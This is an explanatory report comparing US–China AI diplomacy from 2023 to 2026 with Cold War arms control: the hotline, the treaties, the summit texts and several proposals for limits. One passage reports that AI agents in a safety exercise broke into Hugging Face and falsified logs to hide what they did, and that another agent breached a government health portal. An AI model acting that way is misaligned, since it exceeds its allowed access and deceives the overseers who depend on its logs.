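# US–China cooperation on AI risk and the model of nuclear arms control

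## Cold War arms control and the AI terms it is applied to

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and many officials, scholars and company executives worry about the risks of the most advanced systems. A terrorist could use one to help make a biological weapon. A military system could misclassify a naval incident and escalate it into a battle. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of AI altogether, though others consider this speculative. Some proposals for managing these dangers are modeled on Cold War arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union expected each other to cheat, but they still set up a hotline, capped their missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. Supporters of these proposals argue that the United States and China could do something similar for AI.

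*Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes a disagreement over whether the comparison helps. One camp treats nuclear history as a guide where policymakers have little else to go on, while the other thinks it distracts from writing new rules for a technology without precedent. McNamara does not fully side with either camp. He considers some parallels irrelevant, but reciprocal steps to reduce risk seem to him a practical place for great powers to start.

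### Guardrails, limits and nonproliferation

Arms control is any agreement or tacit understanding between rivals to limit, regulate or exchange information about weapons. Unlike disarmament, it usually leaves the rivals armed and still distrustful of each other. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) uses a narrower definition, in which states agree to control how they develop, build, field or use particular weapons. That definition would exclude a hotline, which controls no weapon, although diplomats have long treated such measures as part of arms control.

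A guardrail is a measure that lowers the risk of accident or escalation without capping what either side may build. A guardrail that works by sharing information, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, is usually called a confidence-building measure. The hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union came out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two governments had trouble communicating, according to EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union*. They signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Its text, in the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *Memorandum of Understanding … Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, requires each government to look after the link on its own territory, keep it working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. American officials wanted to reserve the line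 for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy, according to FAS's *Hotline*. Neither side gave up anything or needed inspectors to check whether the line worked.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 was a guardrail for navies. American and Soviet ships had been bumping into each other, and aircraft from both sides had been making threatening passes. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then settled the text in two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to their practical approach and the absence of political attention. In FAS's account, the rules are mostly about seamanship: avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance. China and the United States signed a loosely related agreement in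 January 1998, which FAS lists as a mechanism for consultation on maritime safety.

Limits on testing and on numbers of weapons were harder, because each side had to know whether the other was complying. Checking this is called verification. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which they could detect from a distance. They did not ban underground tests, largely because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

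The first limits on the superpowers' arsenals followed in May 1972. Under SALT I, the agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the two sides froze their launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, they restricted defences against those missiles, reasoning that defences on one side would push the other to build more missiles and might tempt the defended side to strike first. Each government checked compliance without inspectors on the ground, relying on its own intelligence, chiefly from satellites. They could count missile silos this way, but could not see what each missile carried. So although the negotiators' main fear was the warheads, they limited launchers, which both sides could count.

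The United States and the Soviet Union went further in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let inspectors confirm the destruction on site.

In nonproliferation, by contrast, those who have a dangerous technology cooperate to keep others from getting it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their civilian nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations. In return, they get access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes such as power and medicine. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, including China, keep their weapons but accept a duty to negotiate an end to the arms race. The Baruch Plan, a more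 ambitious American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, had failed two decades earlier.

| Measure | What it covered | Who owned it | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Emergency messages between leaders; no weapons | Governments | No formal check; each side ran its own end |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Governments | Their own sensors and intelligence |
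| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Governments for weapons; governments and power companies for civilian plants | IAEA inspections in states without nuclear weapons |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Conduct of warships and military aircraft near each other | Navies | Their own observation and regular meetings |
| SALT I, 1972 | Number of long-range missile launchers | Governments | Their own intelligence, chiefly satellites |
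| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Governments | Their own intelligence, chiefly satellites |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | Governments | On-site inspections and satellites |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads, missiles and bombers | Governments | On-site inspections, data exchanges and satellites |

Cold War arms control agreements dealt almost entirely with government property. Contractors built the missiles, but the state owned them, and governments have kept nuclear weapons "strictly under lock and key", as McNamara puts it. A president who signed a treaty was therefore making commitments about property the government already controlled. The NPT is a partial exception, since IAEA inspectors also visit reactors that belong to private utilities.

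### The order of the agreements, and what is left of them

The US–Soviet hotline was in place within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. Limits on arsenals took almost ten years, and the first treaty under which the two powers destroyed nuclear missiles took twenty-five. Lamberth and Scharre describe arms control as path dependent, meaning that one agreement makes the next easier, and they count the US–Soviet treaties among their examples. The dates are consistent with that account but don't prove it. The test ban followed the hotline by only two months, so the two governments were negotiating both at about the same time. They did not sign the Incidents at Sea agreement, which was clearly a guardrail, until the 1972 Moscow summit, where they also signed SALT I. By then, the Soviet Union had also largely caught up in missiles, and satellites had made it possible to count them. The hotline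 may have come first simply because it required little of either government.

Most of the numerical limits have since ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. The last to end was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and extended in 2021. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that left the two countries without any arms control treaty, unwritten understanding or negotiation on new limits for the first time since the 1970s.

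Attempts to fill the gap left by New START have achieved little. Daryl Kimball reports in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting the treaty's central limits, Donald Trump refused, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new era of arms control that would include China. In February, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have ended in August. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no time frame and announced no arms control talks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball found that by December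 there were still no negotiations with Russia or China in any format. China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

The guardrails have lasted better. Washington and Moscow still apply a range of Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risk, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Both also run nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the United States used them to assure the Kremlin that its defensive posture was not aimed at Russia. The guardrails may have survived because they are sturdy, or because they require so little that neither government would gain anything by leaving. China has barely any such agreements with Washington, although it voluntarily gave notice of two missile tests into the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026.

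### When arms control has succeeded

Lamberth and Scharre examined many attempts at arms control, from papal bans on the crossbow to New START, to find what separated the successes from the failures. They group the factors into whether states want a limit and whether they can make one work.

A government weighs a weapon's military value against what Lamberth and Scharre call its "horribleness", meaning cruelty, indiscriminate effects or a tendency to destabilise. Military value usually outweighs horribleness. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet the nuclear powers have kept them, while most of the world has renounced chemical weapons. Lamberth and Scharre think this is because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective politically. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

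Whether a limit can work depends on four things:

- **Clarity.** The parties must know what they have ruled out, and simple bans have generally held better in war than rules with exceptions. Before the First World War the powers outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles. Germany released its chlorine at Ypres from canisters.
- **Ability to comply.** Governments control their own forces imperfectly. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake; Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and restraint over the bombing of cities collapsed.
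- **Ability to verify.** This involves a trade-off that Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman: the openness that reassures a rival may also show it where to attack.
- **Number of states.** Fewer is better, and for much of the Cold War two were enough.

Reciprocity underlies all four. States mostly hold back because they fear that a rival will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre find that whether an agreement is legally binding makes little difference, since countries have broken treaties and kept informal agreements.

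The US–Soviet nuclear treaties fit this scheme awkwardly because they covered the most valuable weapons in existence and had complicated rules. Lamberth and Scharre answer that only two parties had to agree, and that the treaties restricted what each side built in peacetime rather than what it did in war. The caps were also high enough that each side could still destroy the other, so neither gave up what made the weapons worth having. Limiting AI to a level that both governments consider adequate is therefore a different proposal from asking them to forgo the capability.

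The scheme is limited because it is based on a reading of cases, without measuring how much each condition matters, and because its authors had mainly military uses of AI in mind. They judged a total ban on military AI unworkable, since AI is more like electricity than a particular weapon, but thought states might agree to restrict some applications. They also considered computing hardware an especially valuable point of control because of how AI models are made.

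### How companies make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models lose this status quickly. Lamberth and Scharre used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example in 2023, but it no longer qualifies.

The core of such a model is a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word), measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of rounds, the weights encode a great deal about language, science and computer code. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and work through longer tasks. The finished weights matter most because anyone who has them can run the model.

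Compute is the processing power that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in chips or in arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. A common rule of thumb for training is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text: about two to make the prediction and about four to work out the adjustment. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore requires about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If one specialised chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 10,000 of them need a little over a hundred days. Lamberth and Scharre wrote of thousands of chips running for weeks, and cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The largest runs have grown a good deal since. Training at this scale needs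 buildings, power and a supply of chips that few companies can make, so advocates of limits look to hardware first.

Running the model takes far less compute than training it. Each token of an answer takes about two operations per weight, so a thousand-token answer takes 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, or two seconds of arithmetic for one chip, though in practice the operator needs several chips just to hold the weights in memory. Lamberth and Scharre inferred that compute is a much better point of control before training than after it. This is still broadly true, though newer models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer take more compute to run.

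Private companies do most AI development. During the Cold War, the American military often led in technology and civilian industry adapted the results; McNamara points out that the military now depends much more on what civilian firms invent. These firms also choose between two main ways of giving the public access to a model. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in requests, which allows it to monitor requests, refuse some of them, cut off abusers or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify this open-weight model, including by training it further to remove its refusals.

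Weights can also spread without the company's consent. At two bytes each, the 400 billion weights in the example take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA on the message board 4chan. Meta had meant to restrict access to them but could not recall the copies.

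## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI since 2023

Since 2023, the presidents of the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. The two countries have no agreement on how companies train frontier models or what they do with the weights. Some of the presidents' commitments appear in texts that both governments published. For others, the only evidence is an announcement by one side or one official's remark on television. It is harder for a government to disown a text it published than to ignore the other side's account of a conversation.

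### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, these were the first high-level talks between the two countries on the dangers of AI, and Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a "red phone" for AI emergencies. The two presidents authorised talks between officials, to begin in Switzerland the following year, but did not create a red phone.

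The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The US publicly called the discussion "candid and constructive", and China called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Privately, the Americans were disappointed. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large US delegation had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. China's account is consistent with this. According to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*, a Bulgarian newspaper's summary of a Chinese state radio report, the two sides discussed technological risks and global governance, and Beijing objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

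Americans who dealt with the Chinese side disagree about the reasons for its attitude. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". He also thinks they were less convinced than Americans that anyone would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and so saw losing control of it as a remote problem. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that Chinese officials were so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and he does not think China fell behind by choice. If Sullivan is right, a sufficiently alarming model might change minds in Beijing, but if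 Remler is right, the Chinese delegates already understood the danger and had tactical reasons for playing it down.

Later in 2024 the two governments agreed to arrange a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. There is no record that it took place before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi reached one substantive agreement on AI when they met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their officials had taken more than a year to negotiate this, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

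The commitment covers only the decision to fire nuclear weapons, which the presidents affirmed should remain with people. The Los Angeles Times summarises it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect an attack, the software that interprets their data and the links that carry orders. A government could use AI in all of these and still leave the decision to fire to a person. Neither government had said that it wanted a machine to make that decision, so the commitment required little of them. Sullivan valued it mainly as a precedent, "a breaking of the seal" that proved the two countries could agree on something about AI.

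He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found its officials "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. Xi raised the subject again when he met Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025, listing AI as an area for cooperation along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House's response is unclear, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025).

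### Why the talks resumed in 2026

In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Mythos, because of its capabilities. Industry and government experts regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. One senior American official said the White House wanted a channel but had not yet decided how formal it should be. However, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance.

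Mythos explains the American change of mind better than it explains China's position. Xi had wanted a channel in 2023 and had proposed cooperation on AI months before Anthropic unveiled the model. The Trump administration had been uninterested but now wanted to talk. Mythos may still have affected opinion in China. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair", because they lacked the computing power to keep up.

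The two governments gave different accounts of the Beijing summit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in agricultural purchases, and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. On 19 May, a few days after Trump left, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had discussed AI and agreed to hold talks between their governments. His remarks appear in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. Only China had announced the agreement at that point, but by July American officials were planning talks for September, the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*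 (2026).

Over the summer, an incident in the United States made the idea of an emergency channel less hypothetical. Nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were built on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise, and they falsified logs to try to hide their activity. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, recounts the episode and adds that Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither incident involved China, but an agent that can break into an Australian government portal could presumably break into a Chinese one, and officials in Beijing might then have to work out whether it was an accident or an American attack.

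US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI on 19–20 September, during their regular trade consultations. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

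Trade negotiators were an odd choice to lead the AI talks. US and Soviet naval staffs settled the Incidents at Sea agreement quickly and with little political attention, whereas Bessent and He are senior politicians who also handle tariffs and rare earths. It helps that they meet often and report directly to their presidents. But the AI talks could suffer if the trade talks go badly, and the current trade truce expires in January.

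### The September texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of what the two presidents had agreed. Stan quotes the White House fact sheet. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists the eight points of the Chinese version, and its *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the agency's own English wording.

| | White House fact sheet, 25 September | Chinese list of eight points, 26 September |
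|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), a term to which both leaders had agreed | "Artificial intelligence" throughout |
| Talks | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue | The two sides agreed to establish an AI dialogue |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |
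| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two texts match in substance. Both governments committed in writing to a dialogue and a channel, although the channel did not yet exist. They called the coming exchange the "next" one because they already counted the September consultations as an exchange.

The two sides differed over what to call AI. Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Four days after the summit, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The disagreement did no harm, but it is a reason to be cautious when only one government reports what the other has agreed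 to.

The two governments had also agreed to talk several times before. Biden and Xi authorised talks in 2023, their officials promised a second round in 2024, and Guo announced new talks in May 2026. Lamberth and Scharre expect one agreement to make the next easier. In this case, the idea of a channel outlasted a change of American president, but the talks had to start again.

AI was the seventh of China's eight points, between drug enforcement and a pair of giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. In a separate promise after the eight points, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The promise does not mention AI, but the memorandum might prove as useful as the incident channel if an AI system contributed to a military crisis.

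Bessent suggested that future talks could cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from getting AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The second would be a form of nonproliferation. Neither topic appears in the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views.

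Trump ruled out any slowdown. Before the summit he wrote that both he and China wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports his view that the United States leads China by at least a year and that a country in the lead has no reason to share what it has. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

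Chinese officials wanted nearly the opposite. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026). This was probably a complaint about export controls. Four days later, in Yeni Şafak's account, Guo called the dialogue an important path towards AI that benefits everyone and repeated China's view that the United Nations should have the central role in governing the technology. Both governments could agree to exchange views because doing so committed neither to the other's goals for the talks. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows, though he still sees some value in them as a confidence-building measure.

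### Shenzhen and military decisions

Bessent returned to the subject in a New York speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, nine days before Trump and Xi's next meeting. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel, which implies it was not yet working. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Pre-release testing would bring the companies' work into the talks for the first time, but Bessent was describing an expectation, and no published agreement mentions such testing.

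Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) gives China's account. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for more cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase both governments have used since May for the relationship as a whole. The Chinese account does not connect the plan with AI and contains nothing about military decisions.

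The next day Bessent went further, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He presented the agreement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it. But VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions it.

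Bessent had heard the conversation himself. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists him among the officials at the meeting but no defence minister from either country, which is a little surprising for a meeting that produced an agreement on military operations. Xi may have said something that the Chinese account omits, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to Xi's general remark about human control. The public record does not show which happened, and the September disagreement over "super intelligence" shows that the White House can mistake Chinese politeness for agreement.

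Even if Xi did agree, it is unclear what he agreed to. In one sentence Bessent spoke of "any" military decision that an AI system makes. In another he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would apply to a drone choosing a target, whereas the second might apply only to the order that starts a campaign. "Involved" is also vague, because it covers an officer who spends a few seconds approving a computer's list of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions belong to people. Either version would cover more than the Lima commitment, which concerns only nuclear weapons, but the Lima commitment is in writing.

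Trump's remarks about joint rules were vaguer still. According to UDN, he told Fox News after the meeting that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work together on reasonable rules. VOA reports that he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The two positions are compatible if he means rules that Washington and Beijing negotiate without an international body. But he did not describe any such rule, and the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention one. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported warm words and no major breakthrough.

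No source shows that the exchange promised for November took place, or names anyone who attended. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may have missed the date. The two governments might also regard the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit was meant to advance the dialogue, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

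### What the agreements leave open

The incident channel is the most concrete of these agreements, but it is much less detailed than the 1963 US–Soviet hotline agreement, which set out each government's duties in writing. The hotline was working about ten weeks after that agreement was signed, whereas there is no report that the AI channel is working ten weeks after the Washington summit. Neither government has named the office that would answer a warning, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

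None of the published texts limits AI models. Under them, American and Chinese companies may use as much compute as they can buy, train whatever they like and publish the weights. The two governments have not promised each other data about their companies' models or access to their data centres, and they have set up no means of verification. A dialogue and a hotline don't need verification, because each side notices if the other fails to turn up or answer. The Lima commitment and the one that Bessent reported from Shenzhen do need it, because they concern decisions inside each country's armed forces, where the other government cannot see whether a person or a machine is deciding.

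## The case for AI arms control between the two powers

Supporters of arms control for AI think a dialogue and a hotline are not enough. They want Washington and Beijing to limit who may have the most capable models, how much compute a company may use to train one, or how many chips anyone may run without supervision. They disagree about how far the limits should go and why two rivals would accept them.

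### What Kissinger and Allison took from the Cold War

Henry Kissinger helped negotiate the first limits on Soviet missiles under Richard Nixon. In the last year of his life, he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison called for talks with China about AI. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) accepted that AI and nuclear weapons differ at least as much as they resemble each other, but considered nuclear history the best guide available.

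The main lesson of nuclear arms control is that rivals trying to win can still share some interests. The United States and the Soviet Union both gained from keeping the bomb away from other states. Each also had reason to care how well the other guarded its weapons, since a rogue group that got hold of a Soviet weapon could use it against Americans. So the two governments told each other how they secured their arsenals. Later, once each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, a condition known as mutual assured destruction (MAD), both had to find ways to compete without all-out war.

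Nothing like mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists for AI, so US–Soviet cooperation from before MAD is the more useful precedent. Kissinger and Allison point out that the superpowers found shared interests "even before MAD", while each was still striving for superiority. Without needing to trust each other's intentions, the two countries agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance and stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout.

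Kissinger and Allison also saw that private companies build AI, that nobody can count it like missiles, and that it develops too fast for negotiations lasting decades. Because AI differs from nuclear weapons in these ways, they concluded that governments should start talking sooner, while the US and China were the only countries that could train the most advanced models. Other writers take such differences as evidence that limits won't work.

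Kissinger and Allison's proposals are more modest than the phrase "arms control" suggests, and they name no quantity that either country should cap. They wanted Biden and Xi to meet privately and tell each other how they judged the risks, what they were doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how they kept their companies from exporting dangers. Scientists from both countries would advise them unofficially. In the United States, a commission would propose mandatory safeguards, such as testing new models for extreme risks before release. Formal negotiations would come later, first among the countries with advanced AI programmes, and would aim to create an agency comparable to the IAEA. Biden and Xi discussed AI at Woodside a month after the article appeared, but no formal negotiations on limits have followed.

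Kissinger and Allison were scornful of more drastic proposals, such as Elon Musk's demand for a six-month pause in AI development and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's wish to abolish the technology. They thought these ideas repeated nuclear-era proposals that failed because they required the leading states to give up some of their sovereignty. Their example was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have made an international authority the sole owner of atomic weapons. The Soviet Union rejected it outright. They added that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a rival would use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France, which had American protection, built their own nuclear weapons.

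Anyone who wants real limits has to overcome that record. They could propose letting both powers keep the technology while restricting everyone else, or argue that the most advanced AI would be useless even to the country that built it.

### Ferguson's case for talking while China is behind

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, would let both the United States and China keep powerful AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. It had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. Ferguson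 estimated that the United States would have such a model for at least six months before China did.

Ferguson worries that Xi might act first in the meantime if he expected a crippling American cyberattack. Ferguson thinks the obvious target is Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare Washington to resist. Ferguson doubts that the United States could sustain the contest, because it has spent more on debt interest than on defence since 2024 and has used up an alarming share of its munitions in the war with Iran.

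He therefore wants détente, a deliberate easing of the rivalry, based on arms control that extends to AI. The United States and China would use their "duopoly" on advanced AI to create a nonproliferation regime for models at the level of Mythos, similar to the nuclear regime of the late 1960s. The AI companies would make a binding agreement among themselves to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Ferguson does not specify a threshold, an inspectorate or a penalty. Time is also short. By Anthropic's estimate, open-source models, foreign programmes and others outside anyone's control would match Mythos within six to 18 months, a period that began this autumn.

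Ferguson recognises that the Soviet precedent is awkward for his argument. Moscow did not feel ready to discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces, so the main agreements came only in the 1970s. Ferguson argues that China should talk now "precisely because it is behind" and therefore vulnerable to American pre-emption. But the Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, when its rival had just used the new weapon twice, and it rejected the Baruch Plan and had its own bomb three years later. A limit that freezes both sides where they stand also preserves the gap between them, so being behind gave Moscow a reason to catch up as well as a reason to talk, and it preferred to catch up.

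Part of the argument still holds, because Ferguson is proposing nonproliferation rather than equal ceilings. The superpowers agreed on the test ban in 1963 and the NPT in 1968, when the Soviet Union was still catching up in missiles but already had enough to deter a rational attack. According to Kissinger and Allison, American intelligence estimated in 1962 that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful US first strike. The NPT also let both superpowers keep all the weapons they had. So a country that is behind may well accept nonproliferation before it reaches parity, provided the agreement lets it keep what it has.

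All five of the NPT's recognised nuclear powers had tested a weapon before the treaty opened for signature. But if Washington and Beijing had drawn a line at Mythos in June, China would have been among the countries without such a model. It would presumably have insisted on an exemption, or on waiting until it had such a model. With an exemption, the regime might keep dangerous models from terrorists, but it would do little to reduce the fear of an American attack, on which Ferguson bases his case.

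Events since June fit the Soviet pattern fairly well. In September, China agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel. At the time, Trump put it at least a year behind the United States. So China is willing to talk from a position of weakness, as it has been since 2023, but it has not accepted a limit on its own models.

*The IAEA Solution*, a mathematical model of a technology race, gives Ferguson qualified support. In the model, the leading country shares other discoveries if the country behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. An earlier version, *IAEA Solution* (2022), compares this to the NPT's exchange of civilian nuclear technology for restraint. When the rewards of winning are high, the rivals in the model can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This is probably because a country close behind would rather try to overtake,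 while a leader far ahead sees too little threat to share its discoveries.

On that reasoning, China's position could help a deal, but only if China is moderately behind and the United States offers something in return. Ferguson envisions the United States offering restraint but no technology. Trump has said that a country in the lead has no reason to share what it has.

### Scharre's offer of access

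In a mid-2023 CyberScoop article, *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Paul Scharre, who wrote the study of past arms control with Lamberth, suggested a bargain the leader could offer. Governments would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models, and monitor who is training very capable ones. Countries that joined would get easier access to such models for peaceful purposes. Their scientists could use a model for research, for instance, while the operator blocked requests for help with biological weapons.

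A year later, *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (Scharre, 2024) added detail to the scheme. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which control essential parts of the chip supply chain, would lead the effort. Chipmakers could sell their most specialised chips only to countries that tracked them and knew who was using them. Only licensed companies could train the most capable models. Researchers who could not afford that much compute would use national cloud services or an international centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

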